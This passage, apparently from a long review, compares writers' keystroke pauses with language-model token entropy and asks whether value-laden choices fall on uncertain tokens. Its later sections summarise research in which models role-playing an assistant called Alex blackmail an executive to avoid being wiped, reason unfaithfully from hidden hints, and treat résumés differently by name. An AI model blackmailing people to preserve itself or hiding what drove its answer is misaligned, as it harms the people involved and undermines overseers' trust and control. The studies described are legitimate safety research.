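Typing skill accounts for a good deal of pausing. In Medimorec and Risko's study, the more slowly students typed within words, the more often they paused between words. The correlation was between 0.55 and 0.61, depending on the length of the pause, so typing speed accounts for 30% to 37% of the variation between students. The relationship was weaker for pauses between sentences and not significant for pauses between paragraphs. A slow typist may take longer to reach the next key, or may have to delay planning while attending to the keyboard.

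Uncertainty about the next letter slows typists too, even when someone else has chosen every word. Crump, Lai and Brosowsky (2019), in *Instance theory predicts information theory*, analysed the keystrokes of 346 people who had copied five short English passages. On average, typists took 229 milliseconds to type the first letter of a word and 147 milliseconds to type the second. They also slowed in the middle of long words.

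Psychologists had explained these delays by the time it takes to plan a word or syllable. Crump and colleagues instead calculated the entropy of the letters at each position in English words of one to nine letters, using letter counts from Google's collection of digitised books. Typing was slower where entropy was higher, by about 30 milliseconds per bit. Entropy explained 22% of the variation in typing time across the 45 combinations of position and word length. Taking the preceding letter into account lowered the entropy of later letters, so first letters stood out more clearly as the hardest to predict.

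They suggest that typists absorb these patterns from experience and are faster at keys they have often pressed in the same context. On this account, a delay at the start of a word needn't mean that the typist is planning the word, let alone choosing it. The link between entropy and hesitation is real, but it requires no decision about content. The effect is also far too small to explain a two-second pause, and it concerns averages for each position rather than individual key presses.

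Spelling can cause longer pauses. A person who has decided to write "bureaucracy" may pause before or partway through the word to work out the vowels. Medimorec and Risko list spelling among the possible causes of pauses, along with finding a word, planning, fatigue and mind-wandering, but their method can't distinguish between them. According to Roeser (2026), knowledge of when writers plan their wording and retrieve spellings is still limited.

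### Separating the causes statistically

A log may still contain clues about what caused the pauses, because different processes tend to take different amounts of time. Hall and colleagues looked for these clues with mixture modelling, which can estimate the groups that make up a mixed set of pauses from their lengths. The method works on any mixed set of measurements. For example, if a crowd consists of adults and small children, a graph of everyone's height will have two humps, and a statistician can estimate how many people are in each group and their average height without knowing who belongs to which.

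The researchers recorded 32 university students writing about veganism or social media for 30 minutes. Half had prepared an outline, and the others had written one sentence summing up their view and were then told to draft freely. The researchers measured the whole gap between two words, including the space, and kept only the places where the student moved straight on without revising. For each student, they compared models with one, two and three groups of pauses, using a criterion that penalises unnecessary groups.

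For 23 of the 32 students, the model that best fitted the pauses between words divided them into three groups. A single group was not the best fit for any student. The shortest pauses averaged about 0.27 seconds and made up just over 40% of the total. The middle group averaged 0.40 to 0.44 seconds and was about as large. The longest pauses averaged about 1.3 seconds and made up the remaining 17%. Hall and colleagues propose that the shortest pauses reflect automatic word retrieval, the middle ones phrase planning, and the longest ones reflective thought, such as evaluating the text or deciding what to say next.

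The statistics support the existence of the groups more strongly than they support these labels. A mixture model estimates how many groups there are and how long their pauses last, but it can't show what the students were doing during them. The groups also overlap, so a gap of 0.33 seconds could belong to the shortest or the middle group. The method estimates the proportion of pauses in each group over a whole essay and is much less informative about the pause before one particular word.

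If the labels are right, a two-second threshold misses much of the reflective thought. Hall and colleagues estimate that reflective pauses begin at about 1.4 seconds on average, with large differences between writers. More than four-fifths of the gaps between words still belonged to the two faster groups.

Half an hour of writing contains few sentences, so the data on pauses between sentences were too sparse for firm conclusions. The shorter pauses averaged 1.2 to 1.6 seconds and the longer ones 5.5 to 7.8 seconds. These figures leave out many of the places where a student might have had second thoughts, because they cover only the transitions where the student went straight on to the next sentence, about 55% of the total. In the rest, the student did something else first, such as deleting the end of the sentence or scrolling back to reread.

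Some of these interruptions reflect typing habits rather than reconsideration. One student habitually typed a space at the end of a sentence, deleted it and then added the full stop. The program therefore classified only two of that student's 32 sentence transitions as uninterrupted.

### Planning while typing

Roeser, Conijn and colleagues (2025), in *Typing in tandem*, argue that writers mostly plan their next words while still typing the previous ones, whereas the classic model predicts that writers stop to plan and then type. The team analysed six sets of keystroke data from children and adults writing texts of several sentences.

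The two accounts differ in how planning time affects an interkey interval. Suppose that moving a finger to the next key takes 150 milliseconds and choosing the next word takes 400. If the writer chooses the word and then moves the finger, the interval is 550 milliseconds. If the writer starts choosing 300 milliseconds before finishing the previous word, only 100 milliseconds of choosing remain when the finger starts to move. The word is ready before the finger arrives, so the interval is 150 milliseconds, the same as if there had been no choice to make.

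A pause appears only when planning falls behind. If a choice takes 400 milliseconds and the writer starts it 100 milliseconds early, the pause lasts about 300 milliseconds. Its length shows how late the decision was, not how long it took. Roeser and Torrance conclude in *Flow in mind, flow in fingers* that the length of a pause doesn't directly measure the effort of planning.

Roeser, Conijn and colleagues compared the accounts by fitting two statistical models to the intervals. The first had a single distribution, which they took to represent planning during pauses. The second combined a distribution of fluent intervals with one of hesitant intervals, to represent planning that happens during typing and sometimes falls behind it. The second model predicted all six datasets better, including those from children.

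Two distributions fit better, but that doesn't rule out the classic model. A writer who planned a whole clause during one long pause and then typed it in a burst would also produce a mixture of long and short intervals.

The short intervals between sentences are better evidence. Roeser and Torrance report that around half of the intervals at word and sentence boundaries lasted only about 150 milliseconds. In experiments, people shown a picture and asked to type a single noun or a simple sentence need about a second before the first key press. A writer who starts a new sentence after 150 milliseconds must therefore have begun planning it earlier. The writer could have done some of that planning in a previous pause, by preparing two sentences together, but this seems unlikely to explain so many cases.

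Hall and colleagues put the shorter pauses between sentences at more than a second, which seems to contradict this. Part of the difference is that they timed a longer stretch of typing, from the last letter of one sentence to the first letter of the next, which includes the full stop, the space and usually the shift key. Roeser, Conijn and colleagues analysed the time between consecutive keystrokes. A writer might pause before the full stop and then type the space and the next letter quickly, so a single short interval doesn't rule out a pause nearby.

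When writers did pause, they paused longer before sentences than before words, which fits the idea that larger units take more planning. A long pause is therefore some evidence that a writer had trouble with what came next. But the absence of a pause is poor evidence that the writer made no choice, because writers can plan while they type. Someone summarising the rent-control dispute could settle on "protect" while typing "the law would", and the log would show ordinary typing at position B.

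### Pauses and value judgements

Several of these studies involved opinions. Beattie and Butterworth's speakers defended propositions they agreed with, and the students wrote about mobile phones, junk food, veganism and social media. They must have used many evaluative words and taken a side in many sentences. But none of the researchers compared the pauses before those words and sentences with the pauses before neutral wording. The speech study sorted words by how common and predictable they were, and the keystroke studies sorted pauses by length and position.

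A direct test would compare pauses before evaluative words with pauses before neutral words of similar length, frequency, predictability and position in the sentence. Without those controls, writers might pause longer before "unconscionable" than before "large" only because it is rarer and harder to spell. The test would also have to include choices that aren't visible in a single word, such as which fact to mention first.

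Researchers can also ask writers about their choices. In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking as they write. In stimulated recall, they watch a replay of their writing afterwards and explain what they were doing. Flower and Hayes drew on recordings of writers thinking aloud, but the three writing processes they describe don't separate moral or political choices from other choices. Deciding whether to side with tenants and deciding how many paragraphs to write would both count as planning. A study of value judgements would need to classify what writers say more finely.

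Asking writers to speak while they write may change how they write, and writers who watch a replay may invent a sensible reason for a pause that had none. Writers also make decisions while typing, and a researcher who asks only about long pauses will miss them.

The writing researchers Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished two ways of writing, which helps explain why a pause could mean such different things. In knowledge-telling, writers put down what they know about a topic in roughly the order they recall it. In knowledge-transforming, they select and reorganise ideas to suit a purpose and an audience, and may come to see the subject differently as they do. Deane and colleagues associate knowledge-telling with novices and knowledge-transforming with experts.

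Either kind of writer may take a side. A knowledge-teller who has always heard that rent control protects tenants may write that and pause only to recall the name of the law. A knowledge-transformer may stop at the same sentence to consider whether it is fair to landlords. Both texts could contain the word "protect" and both logs a three-second pause, but only the knowledge-transformer's pause would involve a value judgement.

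Hall and colleagues describe an experiment by Baaijen and Galbraith (2018) that complicates the idea that writers who pause more are thinking harder about their views. Students wrote argumentative essays after preparing either an outline or a single sentence summing up their opinion. They rated their own understanding of the topic before and after writing, and two markers graded the essays.

Among the students who had prepared only a sentence, understanding increased more in those who wrote spontaneously, with short pauses and frequent changes to the words they had just typed. But students in that group who wrote in a more controlled way, with longer pauses and shorter bursts of typing, produced better essays. Neither relationship appeared among the students who had prepared an outline.

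Galbraith's explanation is that people partly form their ideas as they put them into words, a process he calls knowledge-constituting. If so, some writers develop their opinions while typing fluently, and their longest pauses may have more to do with making the essay read well. The experiment had students rate their own understanding but didn't record whether any of them changed their mind about what was right.

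## How far does the comparison between entropy and pausing hold?

Pauses and high token entropy tend to occur in similar places. Writers pause most often between paragraphs and least often between words, and token entropy is much higher at words that start a new step of reasoning than at word endings. The comparison does not hold at the beginning of a text, where a writer may have a lot to plan but a post-trained model's entropy is often close to zero.

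Entropy measures unpredictability by definition, and experiments have linked pauses to it. Both signals reflect choices of wording as well as choices of content. Chukharev, Roeser and Torrance measured the intervals before words in *Lookback supports semi-parallel, just-in-time processing in second language written composition* (2025). When people wrote in their first language, 34% of these intervals belonged to a slower group, with a mean of 536 milliseconds. In a second language, the share was 64% and the mean was 946 milliseconds. Writing in a second language presumably doesn't make people less sure of their opinions, so most of the extra delay probably comes from finding words, grammar and spellings.

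Whether an interval counts as long also depends on where it occurs. *The process-disruption hypothesis* treats an interval within a word as a disfluency if it exceeds one second, and an interval before a word if it exceeds two. A single entropy threshold for every position does not reflect this kind of difference.

### Does a model's uncertainty predict typing time?

*On Factors Influencing Typing Time* (Chen, Levy and Eisape, 2021), the largest study of surprisal and typing, analysed races on TypeRacer, a website where players copy a short text as fast as they can. It compared each word's surprisal, computed with a small language model, with the time that 462 players took to type the word. Each extra bit of surprisal added about 2 milliseconds to the typing time, while each extra letter added about 148.

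The players could read the text before the race and chose none of the words, so predictability affects typing even when there is nothing to decide. Chen and colleagues also included ratings of how positive or negative each word is, the closest this research comes to values. Typing time rose by about 4 milliseconds for each point on a nine-point scale. The researchers call this part of the analysis provisional, and it doesn't show how long people take to choose a loaded word.

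Letter entropy fits typing times much better. When Crump and colleagues accounted for the preceding letter, the share of the variation that entropy explained rose from 22% to 70%, and it reached 88% when they also accounted for whether the letter came first in the word. But these figures are for averages over hundreds of typists, and entropy would predict a single typing time far less well. Their typists were copying text too, and they say it is unclear whether the result extends to composition.

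Translators choose how to word content that is already fixed. *Predicting Human Translation Difficulty with Neural Machine Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2023) used keystroke and eye-tracking data from 312 translators working across 13 language pairs. The best single predictor of how long a translator took to produce a word or phrase was its surprisal under a translation model, given the source sentence and the translation so far. The paper left out entropy, citing earlier results by Wei and by Carl that it predicted translation time less well than surprisal.

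That difference is evidence against a close match between pausing and entropy. If translators slowed down mainly because they had many good options, entropy should predict their timing well, since it depends on all the options, while surprisal depends on the word the translator typed. The results fit better with the idea that unusual words take longer to produce, and they agree with Shriberg and Stolcke's finding that speakers hesitate more before improbable words even when entropy is the same.

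*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) provides the only figures for people composing their own text. The rank correlation between the complexity of the text and the interval before it was 0.35 to 0.55 in composition and below 0.15 in copying. Even a correlation of 0.55 would leave about 70% of the variation in ranks unexplained. These figures call for caution because Condrey defines complexity loosely, with surprisal and grammatical depth as examples, and takes the two conditions from different datasets. Condrey also works for a company, Writerslogic, and proposes the measure as a way to check that a person composed a text. None of these studies compares a current language model's entropy with pauses in free composition, which would test the analogy directly.

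### A pause takes time

Research on pauses usually assumes that a longer pause before a burst of typing signals more mental effort, as *An Active Inference Agent for Modeling Human Translation Processes* explains. Entropy has no such connection with effort, because a standard language model passes every token through the same layers, whether it is finishing the word "hypotenuse" or choosing the verb in a contested sentence. The computation grows with the length of the text but not with the difficulty of the next token.

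The nearest thing to a pause is therefore extra text. A model can write a longer chain of thought before it answers, although this is more like thinking aloud than a silent pause. Developers can also insert waiting tokens, which have no content but give the model more computation before it continues. In earlier work by Goyal and colleagues, the developer set the number of waiting tokens, and the model had to use them all.

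Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Breath*, trained models to choose when to wait. At each step the model can either predict the next token or output a special "don't know" token, which delays its answer until after the next waiting token. If the model may wait only once, training minimises

L = −log[(1 − d) t₁ + d t₂]

Here d is the probability that the model outputs a request to wait, t₁ is the probability it assigns to the correct next token if it answers immediately, and t₂ is the same probability after waiting. If waiting would raise that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, training increases d. If the probability is 0.5 either way, waiting gains nothing. Some runs also reduced the reward by 1% for each step of delay, so that waiting without any gain lowered the reward.

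The model thus learns to wait where more computation would help, which is not necessarily where it is uncertain. Suppose that at position B in the rent-control summary, half of all comparable texts continue with "protect" and half with "restrict", and nothing earlier in the text indicates which word comes next. The entropy is 1 bit, but no amount of computation would improve the prediction. Galashov and colleagues similarly criticize a method by Kim and colleagues that inserts waiting tokens wherever the model's confidence is low.

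Letting the model choose when to answer improved prediction, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, perplexity was 10.67 without waiting tokens, 10.36 with three compulsory ones and 10.13 when the model could answer early. In a smaller Gemma model, waits tended to be long after plural nouns such as "students" and "patients", where a sentence can continue in many ways, and short after "didn" and "according", where the next token is almost fixed.

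The researchers inserted three waiting tokens after every ordinary token, and the model chose only which step's answer counted. An easy token therefore took as much computation as a hard one, so even these waits are not quite pauses. Looped models, which can pass a token through some of their layers repeatedly, are another way to vary the computation.

### Hesitation, certainty and disagreement

A writer can hesitate for a minute and then be certain. The length of a pause is the time before the choice, while entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are when the model draws a token. The table shows the expected results in four situations.

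| Situation | Writer | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling "bureaucracy" after choosing the word | May pause | Almost no entropy after the first token |
| Choosing between "big" and "sizeable" | Often no pause | High entropy |
| Reaching a firm view after long thought | Long pause, then fluent typing | Long chain of thought, then low entropy |
| Repeating a view held from the start | No pause | Low entropy |

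In the third situation, looking for long pauses would find the decision, but looking for high entropy in the model's final answer would not. There might be uncertain tokens earlier, in the chain of thought. Both methods fail in the fourth situation, which covers position C and the students who chose a side on junk food before they began drafting.

Entropy can also be high although no one ever hesitated. A base model learns to match the frequencies in its training text. Suppose half the people who write about rent control always write "protect" and the other half always write "restrict". If the text so far gives no clue to the author's side, the best prediction is 0.5 for each word, with an entropy of 1 bit. The prediction would be the same if every author were torn between the two words and picked one at random. A standard identity separates these cases:

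H(word) = H(word | author) + I(word; author)

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of individual authors. The second is the information the word gives about who the author is, which measures disagreement between authors. The terms are 0 and 1 bit if authors split evenly into two firm camps, and 1 bit and 0 if every author is evenly undecided between the two words. Token entropy is the sum, which is 1 bit in both cases, so it can't distinguish disagreement between authors from individual uncertainty.

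This difference might even make entropy more useful than pausing, because disagreement between people is arguably a better sign of a value-laden choice than one person's hesitation. However, people also differ over whether to write "big" or "sizeable", and that raises entropy just as much. Post-training probably also removes much of the disagreement, since an assistant writes more like one author than a crowd.

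### Going back

Writers can revise what they have written. *IRIS* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring a document's history, classifies a stretch of typing with more than three deletions as reviewing, and separates edits near the writer's current position from edits further away. A writer might type "protect" without pausing, finish the summary, reread it and change the word to "restrict". The keystroke log would record the change at the end of the session, so an analysis of the pause before "protect" would miss the decision.

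A standard model adds tokens in order and can't delete them. It can write "wait" in its chain of thought and try something else, or produce a second draft, but the earlier attempt stays in the text it predicts from. An unlucky token choice can therefore affect everything after it, whereas a writer can remove a bad word before it influences the next paragraph.

Writers also spend time looking back at their text without changing it. In *Brief lookback cues content generation in spontaneous multi-sentence text production*, researchers prompted a language model with the words a writer had just looked at, which brought the model's text closer in meaning to what the writer wrote. Their "very provisional" conclusion is that rereading helps writers recall what they mean to say next. Some pauses may thus be for rereading, which a model doesn't need to do because its attention mechanism can draw on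 all the earlier tokens at every step.

### When does a model settle on an answer?

Entropy would mark the wrong place if a model's internal state had determined the outcome before the relevant words appeared. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point in a chain of thought where the final answer becomes predictable. It studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve.

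They predicted the final answer from unfinished reasoning in three ways. First, they trained a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activations. Second, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. Third, they had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and identify which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, well before Gemini could find an answer in the text. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. In one of these responses, to a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

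On the harder questions in GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three predictions started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where the written reasoning kept pace with the internal signal. The contrast between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

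If a model has mostly settled on an answer early, the uncertain tokens that follow have a limited effect on it. For example, if the model has a 90% chance of giving a particular answer before it starts to reason, the forking values of all the later tokens for that answer add up to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on average, no matter how many of those tokens have high entropy.

Expressions of doubt did vary with confidence, though. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps in the high-confidence MMLU-Redux responses and 4.5% in the others. But they didn't reliably occur near a change in the probe's confidence, and the pattern varied with the model, dataset and analysis settings. A "wait" may therefore be better evidence that a response involved some uncertainty than of where the model resolved it.

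A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has settled on an answer, either. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that probes can detect information that a model never uses. The forced answers help answer this objection, because the model itself produces them and they often match the answer it gives after reasoning in full.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhymed verse provides stronger evidence, because researchers could change the plan as well as detect it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active inside the model at the break between the lines. The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Altering the internal representation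 of the planned word changed both the ending and the words leading up to it.

The earlier words in the line lead up to "rabbit", so the entropy is probably low by the time the model reaches it. That low entropy would make "rabbit" look like one of the least important choices in the line, even though it shaped the rest.

Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if an internal representation both causes a later word and shapes the words before it. They tested this in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found internal features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Switching off such features made the model less likely to write "an" where it was needed.

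Planning of this kind can move entropy to an earlier word. Suppose a model were evenly split between "an accountant" and "a bookkeeper". The article would have 1 bit of entropy and the noun would have none, because the article determines which noun follows. Someone reading the entropy values would see uncertainty about the article, although the real choice was between two professions.

Models vary in how far ahead they plan. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to fit it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and found a distinct signal of the coming rhyme at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested. The probes alone can't show that this signal affects the line. *What's the plan?* (2026) intervened at the line break and could change the rhyme in some models, including the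 27-billion-parameter Gemma3. It also found that planning increased with model size and with instruction tuning. If that trend continues, the entropy of individual words will be a worse guide to choices in large assistants than in the small open-weight models that supply most of the evidence.

### Outcomes that stay open

A model can plan early without settling everything in advance. For a given model, the text so far determines the internal state, and the randomness comes from drawing tokens, so the plan for "rabbit" involves no hidden random draw that entropy fails to record. If the first line leads to "rabbit" on nearly every run, there was little chance of another ending. Otherwise, the plan is only a tendency, and the tokens drawn in the second line can still change it.

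However, an answer that a probe can't yet read may already be determined. A model that multiplies two large numbers might reach the same product on every run, even though no probe could find the product before the model had done the working. Some of the gradual improvement on GPQA-Diamond could come from working of this kind. In one of Boppana and colleagues' easier questions, the model had to say what a line of Python code would print. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for an older version of Python. At step 38, the model considered the difference between versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. A single run can't show whether the model would always have noticed the difference or noticed it by chance in sampling.

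Resampling can show whether an outcome remains open until the model draws a particular word. The sharp forks that Bigelow and colleagues found, some at a single token, are the best evidence that this can happen.

The same test would work for the rent-control summary. Researchers could restart the model many times from just before position B and many times from the beginning. If about half the runs from just before B produced "protect", the draw at B would determine the framing. If almost all the runs from both points produced it, the prompt and the model's training would already have determined the framing, and B would only be where it became visible.

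## Do value-laden choices fall on uncertain tokens?

Forking value can measure the importance of value-laden choices as well as mathematical ones. For the rent-control summary, the outcome could be whether a reader thinks the finished text favours tenants. A choice can strongly affect that judgement and still have almost no entropy. Experiments on refusals and moral dilemmas suggest that this happens in real models, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is in ordinary prose.

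### The rent-control summary, scored by readers

Suppose researchers force each possible token at positions A, B and C, let the model finish the summary many times, and ask readers which side each summary favours. The readers' answers here are invented, and each position is considered separately.

At A, the chance that readers think the summary favours tenants is 50%, whichever synonym for "large" the model wrote. At B, it is 80% after "protect" and 30% after "restrict". At C, it is 90% if the summary opens with the tenants' side and 10% if it opens with the landlords'.

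| Position | Entropy in bits | Chance that readers see it as favouring tenants | Fork probability | Fork consequence | Forking value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.56 | 0.5 after any synonym | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.8 or 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.320 | 0.006 |

At B, the average chance is 0.55 and each word moves it by 0.25, so the forking value is 0.25², or 0.0625. At C, the average chance is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892. The usual opening moves it by 0.008 and the rare one by 0.792, so the forking value is 0.99 × 0.008² + 0.01 × 0.792², or about 0.006.

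Entropy ranks the positions A, B, C, and fork consequence ranks them C, B, A. With other numbers the two rankings would differ less, but the formulas of Zhao and colleagues allow this full reversal because entropy limits the forking value and not the consequence.

B has about ten times the forking value of C, but forking value measures how much the summaries vary, not their average slant. Because the model almost always opens with the tenants' side, readers see 89% of its summaries as favouring tenants. If it opened with each side equally often, the figure would be 50%.

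A more consistent slant also lowers the upper limit on the tokens' total forking value. That limit is 0.25 when readers see half the summaries as favouring tenants, 0.096 when they see 89.2% that way, and zero when every summary favours the same side. Resampling a completely one-sided model would therefore not identify any token as responsible for the slant.

Readers can disagree about the same text, which complicates this arithmetic. The 50% at position A could mean that half the finished summaries favour tenants, or that half the readers of each summary think it favours tenants. In the second case, the variation comes from the readers, so no token can explain it.

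### Blackmail and stated motives

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resampled decisions with a moral outcome, using a scenario by Lynch and colleagues in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe Alex in seven minutes. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe.

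The researchers took 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the endings into six types, from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown. It also sorted the sentences by function, such as stating a wish to survive ("My primary goal is survival"), noting that the affair gave Alex leverage, or making a plan.

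If researchers remove a sentence, the model often writes the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stopped coming back, and counted how many rounds this took. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other kind of sentence.

They then compared the endings of runs in which the idea never returned with the endings of runs that kept the original sentence. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

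KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i))

Here p(i) is the share of runs without the idea that ended in outcome i, and q(i) is the same share for runs with the idea. For self-preservation statements, the divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, each about equally likely, and a natural logarithm, this would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that made plans had a larger effect.

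The result for plans is partly a product of the method. A run in which the model never writes down a plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail, so keeping only such runs almost guarantees a difference. Before the researchers filtered the runs this way, all the categories looked about equally important. The filter should also have favoured finding an effect for self-preservation, so the near-absence of one is more convincing.

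Even so, a motive can have a large effect when the sentence that states it has none. The prompt tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. If that pushes the model towards self-preservation in every run, deleting the sentence that states this motive changes little, because the prompt is still there. Resampling detects only what varies between runs, which is also why it gives position C such a low forking value. Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive, since they examined only the models' text and used one scenario.

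The researchers also tried to deter the models by inserting sentences that, for example, expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other chains of thought had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Resampling until the model wrote such a sentence itself had a much larger effect, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether. Yet the handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as the resampled ones (64.7% of cases compared with 67.4%). The models seem to have reacted to both kinds of sentence but returned to their original plan more often after one they had not written.

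This matters for testing a choice like the one at position C. A landlord-first opening written by researchers might have too little effect, because the model could return to its usual framing. It would be safer to sample thousands of openings and keep the few in which the model began with the landlords on its own.

### Small biases in many places

A text can also be biased without any single decisive choice. In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from *Thought Anchors* multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions where the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

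They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first few sentences of the biased reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations from the model. They repeated this, adding one more sentence each time. The share of hinted answers generally rose gradually and seldom jumped at any one sentence.

Some rise was inevitable because the researchers had chosen reasoning that ended in the hinted answer. But the rise was gradual, which suggests that the hint slightly altered many steps, such as which fact the model recalled or whether it went back to check. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. "Wait" is on Wang, Yu and colleagues' list of high-entropy words, but a reviewer can't inspect the instances that the model left out.

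Such a bias would barely show in entropy, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a summary contains 51 choices between a word that helps tenants and a word that helps landlords, and readers side with whichever group gets more of the choices. If both words are equally likely each time, tenants get the majority half the time. If the model picks the word that helps tenants with 55% probability at each choice, they get the majority about 76% of the time. The entropy of each choice falls only from 1 bit to 0.993, and switching the first choice changes the tenants' chance of a majority by about 9 percentage points.

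Selecting uncertain tokens would find all 51 choices in this example, but entropy doesn't show which way each choice leans. A 55–45 lean towards landlords has the same entropy as a 55–45 lean towards tenants, and a reviewer would have to add up the leans across the whole text to notice either.

The third experiment in *Thought Branches* did measure direction. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The researchers used eight résumés on which its answers varied, and changed only the name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name, continued each chain once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. This let them estimate the effect of a type of sentence without generating hundreds of continuations from each individual sentence.

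For all eight résumés, the chance of an interview rose by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points when the model wrote that the question was only whether to interview the candidate. For one résumé, writing that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered the chance by 5.9 points. Similar sentences can have opposite effects depending on the context. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance by 2.7 points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by about a point for four others.

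The largest gap in decisions was between Black women and White men. Sentences that raised the chance of an interview tended to be more common for Black women, but the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. That regression didn't use resampling, so some of those sentences may have expressed a decision the model had already made.

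The researchers could detect the bias only by comparing the same résumé under different names. Entropy computed for one candidate wouldn't have revealed it. None of the three experiments measured token entropy, so they don't show whether the influential sentences began at uncertain positions.

### Refusals

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, so refusals are a good place to look for a model's settled values. *SDialog* (2025) reports average probabilities for the first token of replies by Llama-3 8B Instruct. The token "I", as in "I can't", averaged 0.95 on harmful requests, while the most likely first token on harmless requests, "Here", averaged only 0.26. The 0.95 average shows that the model was nearly certain how to begin most of its refusals. The 0.26 average doesn't prove that it was uncertain on harmless requests, because it could have been confident about how to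 begin each reply but begun them in different ways.

But low uncertainty about the opening words doesn't necessarily mean low uncertainty about the decision. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained two versions of each of four base models on the same 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary instructions. One version learned to refuse with a stock sentence and then explain why, while the other learned to give only the explanation. The table shows the average entropy of the first token on a separate set of harmful requests, and how often each version complied.

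| Model | Entropy, stock refusal first | Entropy, explanation only | Complied, stock refusal first | Complied, explanation only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 1.11 | 2% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 0.82 | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.77 | 2% | 3% |

The two versions of Llama refused equally often, but one had almost no entropy at its first token, while the other had 1.11, which is above Wang, Yu and colleagues' threshold in either bits or nats. An explanation can begin in many more ways than an apology, which starts with much the same words every time. Both versions had effectively decided to refuse, so the entropy mainly reflects whether the model has a set phrase for its decision.

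Kim and Kim also used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. Llama trained on stock refusals complied with 39% of one set of these questions, compared with 71% for the version trained on explanations. The refusal-trained version's average first-token entropy was 0.25 on these questions and 0.62 on ordinary requests. It was thus more certain how to begin its replies to the dangerous-sounding questions, though it more often wrongly declined to help with them.

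In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing value-laden and ordinary tokens directly. They tested four small instruction-tuned models on 1,000 prompts designed to defeat their safety training. Depending on the model, average entropy per token was 0.48 to 0.91 in refusals and 1.02 to 1.41 in harmful answers. When they sorted tokens into three groups, tokens that described a risk had the lowest entropy, general tokens came next, and tokens that signalled willingness to help had the highest.

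Both extreme groups are value-laden, since one comes from declining a harmful request and the other from going along with it. Value-laden tokens in this data were therefore not consistently more or less uncertain than other tokens. The two groups differed in whether the model was doing what its developers had trained it to do.

The comparison is confounded because the two groups come mostly from different texts. A harmful answer to a strange prompt is unfamiliar to the model, so all its tokens may have higher entropy, including those with no moral content. Shen and colleagues conclude that models intrinsically "know" when to refuse. Kim and Kim's results suggest that at least part of the gap has a simpler explanation, because refusals reuse stock phrases.

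Further training can make a model even more certain of a value-laden choice. When Shen and colleagues rewarded models for low-entropy responses, without telling them which requests were harmful, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 99.1% of attacks, up from 84.3%. A reviewer would find even less uncertainty in the output of a model trained this way.

### Moral dilemmas

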